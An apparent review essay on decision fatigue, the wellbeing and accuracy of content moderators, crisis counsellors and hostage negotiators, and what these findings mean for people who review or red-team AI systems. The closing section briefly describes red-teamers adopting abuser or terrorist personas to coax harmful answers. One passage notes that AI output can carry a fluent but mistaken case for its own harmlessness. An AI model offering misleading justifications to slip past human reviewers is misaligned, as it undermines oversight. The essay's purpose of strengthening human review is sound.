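The parole study helped to popularise the term "decision fatigue", the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) still cites the study as a demonstration of the effect. Health care studies have reported that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day, and that surgeons recommend fewer operations. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues object that researchers can attribute almost any change over a day to decision fatigue if they choose the explanation after seeing the results.

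Andersson and colleagues fixed their predictions and methods, and a journal accepted the plan, before they had access to the data. The data covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, answered by 174 specialist nurses. On each call, the nurse rates on a five-point scale how urgently the patient needs care. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

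In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and the system sends calls to both groups more or less at random. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Chance therefore largely decided whether a patient got a tired nurse, much as in a randomized experiment. A separate test compared calls taken before and after a break during busy stretches of work.

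Neither test supported the predictions. The morning nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher, and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, but both differences were compatible with zero. Before breaks, both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

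That ratio overstates the evidence because it compares "no effect" with an alternative that includes impossibly large effects, such as a ten-point change on a five-point scale. Almost any small result will favour "no effect" in that comparison. The confidence ranges are a better guide. They rule out a rise of more than about 0.15 points in the average rating, which is still a strong result after a nearly full work shift.

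In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the calls themselves had changed, for instance because other clinics had closed, although the rise looks just like decision fatigue. Many earlier studies relied on this kind of comparison between times of day.

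But Andersson and colleagues did not check whether the ratings were correct. If tired nurses overrated some patients and underrated others, the average could stay the same while accuracy fell. The nurses also had software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have protected them from the effects of fatigue.

### Reviewing AI output in batches

People who review finished AI output, such as medical summaries or blocks of code, at their own pace work much as mammogram readers do. Concerns about accuracy give little reason to limit their sessions strictly to 20 or 30 minutes. An employer should still expect reviewers to flag less as a session goes on, so the same borderline summary may fail at nine o'clock and pass at eleven. Shuffling the order keeps the same kind of output from always landing at the end of a session, and lets the employer measure the decline in flagging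 without the sorting problem in the Norwegian data.

Breaks partly reverse this drift. After 20 minutes away, the English readers recalled more women again, though fewer than after a night's rest. The researchers counted this as a drawback because it meant unnecessary worry and tests for healthy women. A reviewer checking code for a hospital's drug pumps might welcome the extra suspicion, because a missed bug could kill someone, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

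These findings carry over poorly to people who approve an agent's actions one after another. The Norwegian radiologists' criterion moved by about 0.12 standard deviations between the 10th case and the 150th. If a stricter criterion alone explained why Anthropic's testers went from refusing 17% of dangerous commands to refusing 5%, it would have had to move by about 0.7 standard deviations within some 50 prompts. The testers had less training for their task than the radiologists and much less at stake. An AI system's output, unlike a mammogram, may also come with a fluent but mistaken explanation of why it is harmless.

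None of these studies measured how the readers, nurses or judges felt. Andersson and colleagues say that they dispute only the effect of fatigue on decisions, and that employers may have good reason to reduce fatigue for the workers' sake.

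## Content moderators

Content moderators look through posts, images and videos for anything that breaks a platform's rules. Their task resembles that of baggage screeners and mammogram readers, except that viewing the material can be harmful. Researchers have therefore concentrated on moderators' health and know much less about their accuracy.

### The job

Users or automated systems flag material, and moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to judge each item, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). Employers can expect moderators to decide correctly more than 95% of the time, on as many as a thousand items a shift. Such quotas can keep moderators from taking breaks, according to *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024).

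Some flagged items are only spam, but most moderators also see disturbing material. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 90% handled pornographic or explicit material, 68% handled content involving terrorism, and 66% handled content involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. On average, they spent three hours a day on distressing material.

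Others spend much longer. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes working days of eight to ten hours at African outsourcing companies that moderate for Meta and TikTok. Managers there track how continuously each person uses the system. One moderator, called Bogale in the paper, had to review about 20 videos an hour. When he finished early, he kept refreshing an empty queue so that his figures would not drop. Moderators in Kenya have also worked directly on AI safety, labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI to help screen ChatGPT.

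### Questionnaires and diagnoses

In the international group, 26% scored above the questionnaire cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. Among only the 90 survey respondents who reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8%.

Scoring above a cut-off is not a diagnosis, so Gauthier and colleagues also arranged clinical interviews with a smaller group of 19 moderators and 26 data labelling or technical support workers near Seattle. The labelling and support workers had similar pay and education to the moderators but did not expect to see distressing material.

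| | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 | 8 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 | 7 |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 17 | 13 |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 | 10 |

Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one of them with it. The questionnaire's 26% probably overstates how many moderators have PTSD, although one case in 19 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 26%.

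Gauthier and colleagues also report a very large difference in PTSD symptoms, which were 1.5 standard deviations more severe in moderators than in the comparison group. Much of this difference may come from the scoring. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. The diagnostic manual counts repeated exposure to disturbing images at work, so all 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did. The other 25 appear to have scored zero automatically. The moderators averaged only 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80.

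The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. The researchers calculated that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators had one, compared with nobody in the comparison group. More moderators had been depressed in the past, but nobody had assessed them before they took the job, so the depression may have come first. Three months later the two groups no longer differed reliably in depression. The comparison group had more drinking problems, so it was not healthier in every respect. Microsoft paid for the research but had no part in its design or analysis.

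### How much depends on exposure

If the material causes the harm, moderators who see more of it should be worse off. Spence and colleagues tested this with an anonymous online survey of 167 moderators, most of them women and most in Europe. More than half scored in the clinical range on the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress. Moderators who saw distressing material every day reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month.

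Distressed people may have been more willing to answer a survey that reached them through social media. Spence and DeMarco reduced that problem by surveying a single company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Daily exposure was again associated with more distress.

| How often moderators saw distressing material | Average distress score |
|---|---|
| Daily | 16.9 |
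| Weekly or monthly | 12.7 |
| Less often | 12.3 |

Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but the scores jump once rather than rising steadily with exposure. Moderators exposed weekly or monthly were hardly worse off than those who rarely saw distressing material. The surveys also relied on moderators to judge how often they saw such material, and those already struggling may count more of what they see as distressing.

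Whether these scores are unusually high depends on the baseline. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 in the general population, whereas Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9 for the same questionnaire. The company's overall average was 10.7, more than double the first baseline but close to the second. The choice of baseline does not affect the difference between daily and less frequent exposure.

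Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable link between symptoms and daily hours spent on distressing material. Both results can be true. Most of the moderators in this study spent around four hours or less a day on such material, perhaps because employers had set limits, so the analysis mainly compared people with moderate daily exposure. It could not show the effect of eight hours a day, or how moderators would compare with people who rarely see such material.

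### The workplace and the worker

When Spence and colleagues added three features of the job to their analysis, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. Moderators were less distressed if they could talk to supportive colleagues and heard how their work helped users, and more distressed if they felt bad about taking breaks.

Spence and colleagues infer that a good workplace protects moderators from the effects of the material. That may be right, but they did not test whether exposure harmed moderators less if they had supportive coworkers. Distress can also make coworkers seem less supportive and breaks harder to enjoy. A link that loses significance in a survey of this size may still exist but be harder to detect.

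Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who thought their employer cared little about wellness were more depressed, in both the international and the US groups. They did not find the same association for PTSD. The best predictor of both conditions was how often moderators had harsh thoughts about themselves and their future. Such thoughts are also part of depression, so using them to predict it comes close to measuring the same thing twice. They also predicted symptoms three months later, but the analysis did not adjust for the symptoms people already had.

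Coping by avoidance, such as denial or drinking, was associated with worse symptoms in both Gauthier's research and Spence and DeMarco's. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, tackling the source of a problem was associated with less distress. Employers should be careful about advising moderators to do this, because a moderator with a fixed quota and no control over the queue can solve few problems alone.

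Abdelkadir and colleagues give the fullest account of what else can wear moderators down. They surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. The average distress score was 21.9, about twice the average at Spence and DeMarco's company, and 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress.

In the interviews, people described job advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" that hid the nature of the work. Many had moved abroad for the job and were living with expired work permits, afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling relatives what they had seen. Some said they were paid too little to see a counsellor of their own.

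In the researchers' statistical model, more frequent exposure still predicted more distress. Each step up a seven-step frequency scale added 0.9 points, a difference of about 5.4 points between rare exposure and exposure several times a day. Among former moderators, being without another job added 4.1 points. Someone who has left moderation and cannot find work may therefore carry almost as much extra distress as someone exposed several times a day.

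The survey is less useful for estimating how common distress is among African moderators, because the team recruited through moderators' online groups, 62% of respondents had left the work, and no current Meta moderators took part. Former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage, and several people described flashbacks and fear long after they left. But distressed people may also be more likely to leave, and the survey did not follow anyone from one job to the next.

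### Repeated claims seem truer

Moderators often see the same false claim many times. People tend to rate a claim as more accurate when they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professional moderators are susceptible to it.

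Researchers recruited 199 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

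That is about three extra headlines in every hundred after one earlier viewing. The increase was similar for true and false headlines, so the moderators became more inclined to believe anything familiar, but not noticeably worse at telling true from false. In signal detection terms, this is a change of criterion. When the same falsehoods keep returning to a queue, that change would make moderators miss the claims that are spreading most.

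Lin and colleagues then tried a remedy on 239 other moderators at the company. When they first saw the headlines, some moderators rated how interesting they were, as before, while the rest rated how accurate they were. Repetition made false headlines more believable only among those who had rated interest. The same remedy had worked in larger samples of the general public in India and the Philippines.

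The accuracy group may have kept thinking critically about the headlines, or may have remembered their first answers and repeated them a few minutes later. Either would help at work, but remembering an answer protects people only if the answer was right. Of the 289 people who started the experiment, 50 did not finish, and the researchers could not tell which group those 50 had been in.

Warning people that some claims might be false does not seem to reduce the illusory truth effect the way judging each claim at first sight does. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no reliable difference in the effect between studies that gave such a warning and studies that did not. Judging each claim takes more effort than hearing a warning, which may be why it works better.

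The headline experiments measured whether people believed a claim, not whether they would remove a post. Real moderators already judge each item, but often by whether it breaks a rule about hate or nudity rather than whether it is true. Someone who reviews AI-written summaries could likewise come to believe an invented fact that a model keeps repeating. Asking the reviewer to decide whether the fact is correct when it first appears would be an easy precaution.

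### Distress and mistakes

None of these studies shows that distressed moderators make more mistakes, because none measured both distress and the accuracy of decisions. Gauthier, Spence, Abdelkadir and their colleagues measured symptoms. Lin and colleagues measured judgments of accuracy, and repetition can mislead people even when they feel well.

Distress could plausibly lead moderators to remove too much or too little. A moderator who dreads an image may remove it quickly and wrongly, while another may stop reacting. One former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that things that should never be normal had become normal to him. Someone in that state might flag only more extreme images. But he was also describing himself outside work, and he may have applied the platform's written rules as accurately as ever.

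Some companies already audit moderators' decisions. With the moderators' consent, independent researchers could combine those audits with regular measures of distress to check whether a person makes more errors in the weeks when they feel worse. The researchers would have to keep individual results from managers, or moderators would have good reason to hide their symptoms.

Speed alone would be a poor measure of fatigue or stress. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions could reveal stress in a moderator, but baggage screeners became faster as their sessions went on. An employer who watches only for slowness could miss a moderator who has begun to skim.

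### Softening the material

Several research teams have tried to make the material less upsetting without hiding what a moderator needs to see. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments with images and video. In one experiment, blurring images or showing them in grey improved people's mood without reducing their accuracy. Letting people choose when to uncover a blurred image also reduced distress. In an experiment with video, a cartoon effect helped most with negative emotions.

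Moderators who work under an accuracy target may find that obscuring images hinders their work. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a tool that greyed out parts of an image made people miss violations, because they needed to see the picture clearly to identify which rule it broke. This is one person's account of one tool, but a short experiment with simple categories might not reveal this risk.

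Text is harder to soften because the harm comes from its meaning. HateBuffer covers mentions of the targeted group with a grey box and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In one comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", it changed that word to "embarrassing moment". The full version lets moderators click to see the original words.

Park and colleagues tested it on 80 people, who each judged 100 Korean comments, half of them hateful. Only 11 had ever worked as moderators, paid or unpaid. The table gives the averages for each group of 20. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and hit rates.

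| Version | Hateful comments removed (hit rate) | Harmless comments removed (false alarm rate) | Overall accuracy | Minutes taken | Mood before and after, from −24 to +24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 4% | 79% | 18.1 | 12.0 → 2.0 |
| Target hidden | 54% | 4% | 75% | 18.1 | 10.7 → 2.7 |
| Milder wording | 67% | 7% | 80% | 26.1 | 10.4 → 0.2 |
| Both, with originals on request | 71% | 13% | 79% | 25.2 | 10.4 → −0.3 |

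Mood fell sharply in every group, and HateBuffer did not reduce that fall or lessen fatigue. People who saw softened comments rated them as less hateful, and 75% of those who had only the milder wording said it had protected their wellbeing. But each person tried only one version, so they had little basis for comparison. With only 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small or moderate benefit.

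Park and colleagues emphasise that accuracy held up and that the hit rate rose slightly, though the rise was not statistically significant. However, people with the full version removed not only more hateful comments but also about three times as many harmless ones, so they may simply have become more willing to delete comments.

The two versions with milder wording took about 40% longer. A moderator with a fixed quota would have to rush or work longer, and either could cancel out a small benefit. If the employer cut the quota instead, moderators would read fewer hateful comments in a shift, which might help them more than the milder wording does.

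### Pleasant pictures in breaks

In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) tested whether looking at pictures during breaks could cheer up people moderating content. The 387 participants, nearly all of whom had worked as moderators, judged offensive posts for about 45 minutes, with a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks, some saw pictures of baby animals, some saw beautiful landscapes, and the rest saw only the words "Take a break!"

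The pictures did not reduce stress. Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw either kind of picture were more tired and more distressed afterwards than those who saw none. Cook and colleagues suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, or made the next offensive post seem worse by contrast, but they did not measure either reaction.

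The result should be replicated before anyone concludes that pleasant pictures are harmful. Random assignment failed, so participants chose one of three nearly identical links, and their choices may not have been quite random. Park and colleagues also mention an experiment in which pleasant videos during breaks did improve the mood of people labelling footage of car accidents. Everyone in Cook's experiment took breaks, so it cannot show whether the breaks themselves helped.

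Moderators might also respond differently to something they had chosen themselves. A moderator at one African company said he would have liked to watch football highlights or listen to music during breaks, but the company blocked those sites. Letting moderators choose how to spend their breaks costs an employer little and doesn't require it to guess what will cheer them up.

### Training and counselling

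TaskUs offers its moderators a resilience training programme. In *Longitudinal Comparison of Psychological Outcomes of Professional Content Moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues followed 311 eligible moderators over roughly their first year in the job. Neither secondary traumatic stress, the programme's main target, nor perceived stress changed significantly. Burnout fell slightly, but so did resilience and the satisfaction people took from helping others.

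Savio and colleagues, who all work for TaskUs, consider it encouraging that trauma symptoms did not increase. It might be, if symptoms would have risen without the programme, but nobody can tell without a similar group that had no access to it. The people who found the work hardest may also have left before the later measurements, which would make the remaining group look healthier.

Counselling has mixed results. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who did not, but no less general distress. About 61% said having the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. A benefit could easily be hard to detect in a single survey, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help.

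Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, whether or not they used the service. The African interviews by Abdelkadir and colleagues show how such worries can arise. Several moderators said that managers had learned what people told their counsellors. Every moderator interviewed found the company's programme unhelpful. One therapist asked a moderator to describe the worst part of an image, which made the moderator imagine it again.

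There were also too few therapists. Tanisha, one of the moderators interviewed, calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, on a shift of more than 200. Employers therefore can't conclude much about counselling from the failure of programmes like this one. Moderators asked for trauma-trained therapists who didn't work for their employer, which would be a fairer test.

### Limits on daily exposure

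Exposure limits directly reduce how much of the material moderators see, but these surveys cannot show where to set them. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily and weekly limits, as well as periods of other work lasting weeks or months. They also call for studies that measure what happens when a company changes its limits.

Scheduling is hard because managers must decide how to divide distressing material among moderators as well as how many hours to allow. Suppose a team of ten has to review 20 hours of such material each day. Everyone could review it for two hours daily, or four people could review it for five hours each, in rotation, so that each person saw it on two days a week.

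Spence and DeMarco's results favour the rotation, since people with weekly or monthly exposure were much less distressed than those with daily exposure. But five hours is more than most of Gauthier's moderators did in a day, and a long session could be worse for the moderator and lead to worse decisions. A company could try each schedule with different teams and compare distress and audited errors. If it cut the hours but kept the old quota, moderators would see just as much material and have less time to judge it.

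## Crisis-line counsellors and police negotiators

Crisis-line counsellors and police negotiators talk directly to the person in distress, whereas moderators judge material made by others. A counsellor may be talking to someone about to attempt suicide, and a negotiator to someone who has taken hostages. Both have to control their own feelings through a long, tense conversation and still notice what matters in it. Researchers have listened in on thousands of crisis-line calls, so they know more about the quality of counsellors' work than about the quality of moderators' decisions.

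### Displaying a feeling and inducing one

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the idea of emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book about how employers got flight attendants and bill collectors to manage their moods with customers. She argued that this effort is part of what they sell for their wage.

Hochschild saw workers use two techniques from the theatre, as Grandey and Gabriel (2015) explain in *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads*. In surface acting, the worker changes only the outward display, as when a counsellor keeps a warm voice while still irritated by a caller. In deep acting, the worker tries to change the feeling itself. The counsellor might think about what the caller has been through until the warmth is real. Staying neutral also takes effort. In an experiment with people conducting polls on a campus, those who had to appear neutral did more surface acting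 than those who had to appear cheerful.

Surface acting is linked much more closely to how workers feel than to how well they work. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011) pooled 95 studies. Surface acting and the mismatch between felt and required emotion correlated with poor wellbeing at 0.39 to 0.48, but with performance at only −0.05 to −0.20, which accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in performance. Deep acting had little correlation with poor wellbeing and was associated with better emotional displays (0.18) and more satisfied customers (0.37). In *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, Humphrey pooled 175 studies and likewise concluded that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers, depending on the technique.

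Exhaustion may explain the small loss of performance. *Revisiting the Effect of Emotional Labor* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2020) followed 82 service teams at a Chinese electronics company. Workers who did more surface acting were more exhausted, and more exhausted workers performed worse at their tasks.

Grandey and Gabriel give reasons to distrust some of these figures. Questionnaires about surface acting include some questions about stress and bad moods, which inflates the correlation with poor wellbeing, and questionnaires about deep acting partly measure motivation. When experimenters told people which technique to use, hiding a feeling changed their display more effectively than rethinking the situation did. The survey result was the opposite.

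This research also tends to measure performance by friendliness or customer satisfaction. A counsellor can sound warm for a whole call and still forget to ask whether the caller has a suicide plan. Studies of smiling and customer loyalty are therefore poor evidence about whether emotional labour makes people miss things.

### What a shift does to a counsellor

Kitchingman, Caputi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 110 telephone crisis workers, most of them volunteers, for *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*. The workers answered questions just before and just after a shift at Lifeline Australia, and again a week later. On average they took seven calls and spent 115 minutes talking. The table shows their average moods, each on a scale from 0 to 20.

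| Mood | Just before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Energy | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Tension | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Confusion | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Dejection | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Anger | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Kitchingman and colleagues report that overall mood got worse over the shift, but lost energy accounts for the whole change. Their overall score adds up five unpleasant moods and subtracts energy, and the unpleasant moods together fell slightly, from 8.9 to 8.1. They take the worse overall score as support for the idea that empathy passes a caller's distress on to the helper. However, the workers finished more tired but calmer and less confused, which looks more like the effect of a demanding two hours than absorbed distress. The study had no comparison group doing other work, so it can't show how much of the tiredness came from the callers.

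The workers also rated, from 0 to 10, how much psychological symptoms had disrupted their crisis-line work over the past week. The average rose from 0.41 before the shift to 0.72 in the week after, a statistically significant but very small increase. The number of people reporting high disruption fell from three to two. All of these answers were self-reported, and nobody checked them against the calls. Kitchingman and colleagues suspect that some workers hid symptoms to seem fit for the job. The study also excluded 14 people who worked more than one shift a week, who might have been the most tired.

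Other surveys find more distress, though the numbers depend heavily on the question asked. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (Willems, Drossaert and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, with estimates of the share of volunteers who had problems ranging from 3% to 77%. In one study, more than half of volunteers had felt burned out at some time. In another, only 6% scored moderate or high on emotional exhaustion. None of the 13 studies was a trial or followed volunteers over a long period.

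*Holding the Line* (Sercombe, Devine and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 422 people who worked at 38 Australian helplines. About 30% reported high or very high distress, compared with roughly 10% of the general population. But 40% had experienced suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives, so some of the distress may not have come from the job. Many blamed callers who expected more than the service could give (44%), argued (41%) or wanted sexual gratification (40%).

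Evidence linking working hours to strain is mixed. In a 1993 study by Mishara and Giroux, which Willems and colleagues include, volunteers who had spent more time on calls during a shift felt more stress afterwards. Sercombe and colleagues found no link between monthly hours and distress after adjusting for other differences. However, their respondents averaged only about 40 hours a month, and monthly hours are a poor measure of the strain of any one shift.

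### How well counsellors help

For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*, Mishara and colleagues (2007) silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American crisis network and rated what the counsellors did. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) gives the results for 1,431 of the calls. In half of them, counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6% fell below a minimum standard because of failings such as a lack of empathy or respect. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two others, the research team started an emergency rescue because the counsellor had not.

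These results do not link the failures to tiredness or distress. Tired counsellors presumably worked at every centre, yet quality varied greatly between centres, which suggests that training and local policy mattered.

Practice seems to help. In a later study by Mishara and colleagues of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, the caller's suicidal urgency rose during 12.2% of calls with less experienced helpers and 5.4% of calls with helpers who had at least 140 hours of experience. An American study of 491 callers at imminent risk found that each extra four-hour shift a helper worked per week was associated with 8% higher odds of getting the caller to cooperate in staying safe. One would expect the opposite if longer weeks wore helpers down. But the helpers reported on their own calls, and people who cope well may volunteer for more shifts.

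A randomised trial tested whether suicide-intervention training makes crisis-line counsellors more effective. Across 1,507 monitored calls, callers who spoke to trained counsellors had 74% higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end. But the trained counsellors did not assess risk more thoroughly, as they were no more likely to ask about suicide plans, intent or earlier attempts.

Callers' opinions can't fill that gap. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports that nearly 98% of suicidal callers said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. These results are encouraging about the service, but a caller who felt understood may not know that the counsellor forgot to ask an important question, and researchers cannot interview callers who later died.

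### Whether distress makes the help worse

As with moderators, researchers have mostly measured either counsellors' distress or the quality of their work, but not both. Kitchingman and colleagues came a little closer with a national survey of 210 Australian telephone crisis workers. Workers whose symptoms had interfered more with their lives in the past month said they were less inclined to use the recommended skills with callers. But the survey measured only intentions, and a tired counsellor may do better or worse than intended. Kitchingman and colleagues also cite a survey in which 60% of psychologists admitted practising therapy when too distressed to be effective, but this figure also depends on the psychologists' own judgment.

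Better evidence comes from therapists who treat PTSD in American veterans. Sayer, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Clinician Burnout and Effectiveness of Guideline-Recommended Psychotherapies* (2024), asked 165 therapists one question about burnout and then followed 1,268 patients who started treatment with them over the next year. Symptoms improved meaningfully in 36.8% of patients whose therapists were not burned out and 28.3% of patients whose therapists were burned out, a difference of about one patient in 12. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of improvement were 37% lower with a burned-out therapist (95% confidence interval, 15% to 52% lower).

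These outcomes came from the patients' own symptom scores, so a pessimistic therapist could not have produced the difference by underrating the results. Sayer and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the treatment records and did not find one. Patients of burned-out therapists dropped out no more often, their sessions were no further apart, and the therapists covered the essential parts of the treatment just as fully. However, the therapists reported their own coverage on checklists, and a burned-out therapist may complete every step but listen less closely.

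The study doesn't prove that burnout caused the worse results. A badly run clinic could exhaust its therapists and, separately, worsen its patients' results. Burnout also builds up over months, so the finding doesn't show what happens at the end of one long shift. Even so, the study connects the worker's state to the quality of the work more directly than any of the crisis-line surveys do. An employer who checks only that a reviewer of AI output has completed every step could miss a similar decline in the quality of the reviews.

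### How police negotiators divide the work

Police negotiators try to build rapport with the person, calm strong emotions, gather information and buy time. *Crisis Hostage Negotiation* outlines the FBI's five-stage model: active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and a change in behaviour. Working through the stages can take hours, and the FBI recommends at least three negotiators for every incident.

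The primary negotiator does the talking, so the person hears one consistent voice. A coach listens to the whole conversation and suggests what to say, usually in written notes, according to Go Law Enforcement's *What It Takes to Be a Detective and Hostage Negotiator*. The coach can catch a hint that the negotiator missed while working out the next sentence. Police1, a website for police officers, argues that someone negotiating alone has nobody to ask for guidance, and that the stress of a telephone negotiation often leaves the negotiator unsure what to say next.

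A team leader works on the overall strategy and deals with the other police units. Ideally, the leader holds the same rank as the head of the tactical team, which would carry out any assault, so that the case for more talking gets a fair hearing. A commander who is not on the phone decides when to end the talking and send in the tactical team. This separation protects against the effects of rapport, since a negotiator who has spent five hours earning a hostage-taker's trust may struggle to tell whether he is stalling, or may be too angry with him to judge fairly.

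In long incidents, a fresh negotiator relieves the one who has been speaking. This limits time on task but puts rapport at risk, because the person in crisis now has to trust a stranger. A coach who has listened to the whole conversation can probably take over with less disruption than someone who has just arrived.

The case for this structure makes sense, but it rests on practical experience. *A Team Approach to Crisis Negotiation* (2019) compares the second negotiator to a sniper's spotter but does not test the idea. Police1 offers no measurements for its claim that a team reduces the speaker's stress. Police could test the structure in training exercises, since withholding a coach in half of real hostage incidents would be hard to justify. An actor playing the hostage-taker could drop the same ten clues into every conversation, and trainers could compare how many were noticed with and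 without a coach. They could also check whether the coach's notes distract the speaker.

Mishara's monitored calls come closest to testing whether a second listener helps. The silent monitors recognised two emergencies in which the counsellor had failed to act. These cases show that a listener who does not have to speak can notice what the counsellor misses, or act when the counsellor does not. But two cases are too few to estimate how often a second listener would help, and the monitors were there to do research, not to coach. RAND, a research institute, has since written a monitoring protocol that crisis centres could use for routine quality checks.

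### What people who question AI could copy

A company that has people question an AI system for hours could give some of them a silent partner who reads the conversation live. The partner might notice a harmful answer that the tester missed, or see that the tester has stopped challenging the system. The partner should write down a judgment before the two talk, because otherwise they may simply agree with each other. To find out whether partners are worth the money, the company could assign them to sessions at random and compare the faults found per hour of paid work, since a pair costs twice as much as one person. Tests of an unreleased system, unlike crisis calls, can usually wait a day for review, so a cheaper alternative is to have a rested colleague read the transcript the next day.

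Someone outside the conversation could also decide how serious a fault is and whether to continue a line of questioning. After six hours of coaxing, a tester may overrate an answer because it took so much work to get, or may have seen so many bad answers that another one seems normal. That person will need the tester's notes, because a transcript alone may not show how easily an ordinary user could get the same result.

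Debriefing can mean reviewing the findings from a session or talking about how it felt, and there is little evidence that the second helps. Willems and colleagues report that volunteers with supportive supervisors and co-workers tend to be less burned out and more satisfied, but distress may make colleagues seem less supportive, as it may among moderators. At Lifeline, the link between distress and impairment was stronger among workers who had turned to the in-shift support person in the week after their shift, and weaker among those who had seen a mental health professional. Only 16 people had turned to the support person and only two had seen a professional, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether either kind of support works.

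Crisis-line volunteers in these studies seldom learned what happened to a caller, and this uncertainty contributed to burnout. To reduce similar uncertainty among testers, a company could easily take the more modest step of telling them which of their reported faults have been fixed.

The comparison with crisis work fails in an important respect, because no distressed person depends on the tester. A counsellor who breaks off a call may leave someone in danger, but a tester can stop and carry on tomorrow, so long unbroken sessions are much harder to justify in testing. Negotiators also prolong conversations partly because the other person may calm down. An AI system doesn't get tired, so a longer session wears down only the human.

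The advice to prefer deep acting may not carry over either. Most emotional labour research covers jobs that call for friendliness, and a counsellor who works up real compassion ends up feeling something many people value. A tester playing an abuser or a person in despair would have to work up cruelty or hopelessness. Surface acting may be safer in these roles, and it may also take less effort in a typed conversation, where nobody sees the tester's face or hears their voice. Typing does not necessarily make the job easier, though, as Sercombe and colleagues found that people who gave crisis support by chat were slightly more distressed than those who gave it by telephone, by about two points on a scale from 10 to 50.

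## People who test AI by provoking harmful answers

Some red-teamers are employees, some work on short contracts, and some volunteer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 hacking conference where more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful content out of the largest language models. It also notes that there is little empirical research on how this work affects the people who do it. The research since then consists mostly of interviews and small surveys.

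### A day's work

Gillespie and colleagues divide the job into steps. The tester takes on a persona, such as a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, and invents a plan that this person might use against the system. Some personas are innocent, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. The tester then judges whether the system's answer could do harm, records the answer and how they got it, and starts again.

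Preparation can be unpleasant too. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one tester described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language, then bringing what they learned back to the team.

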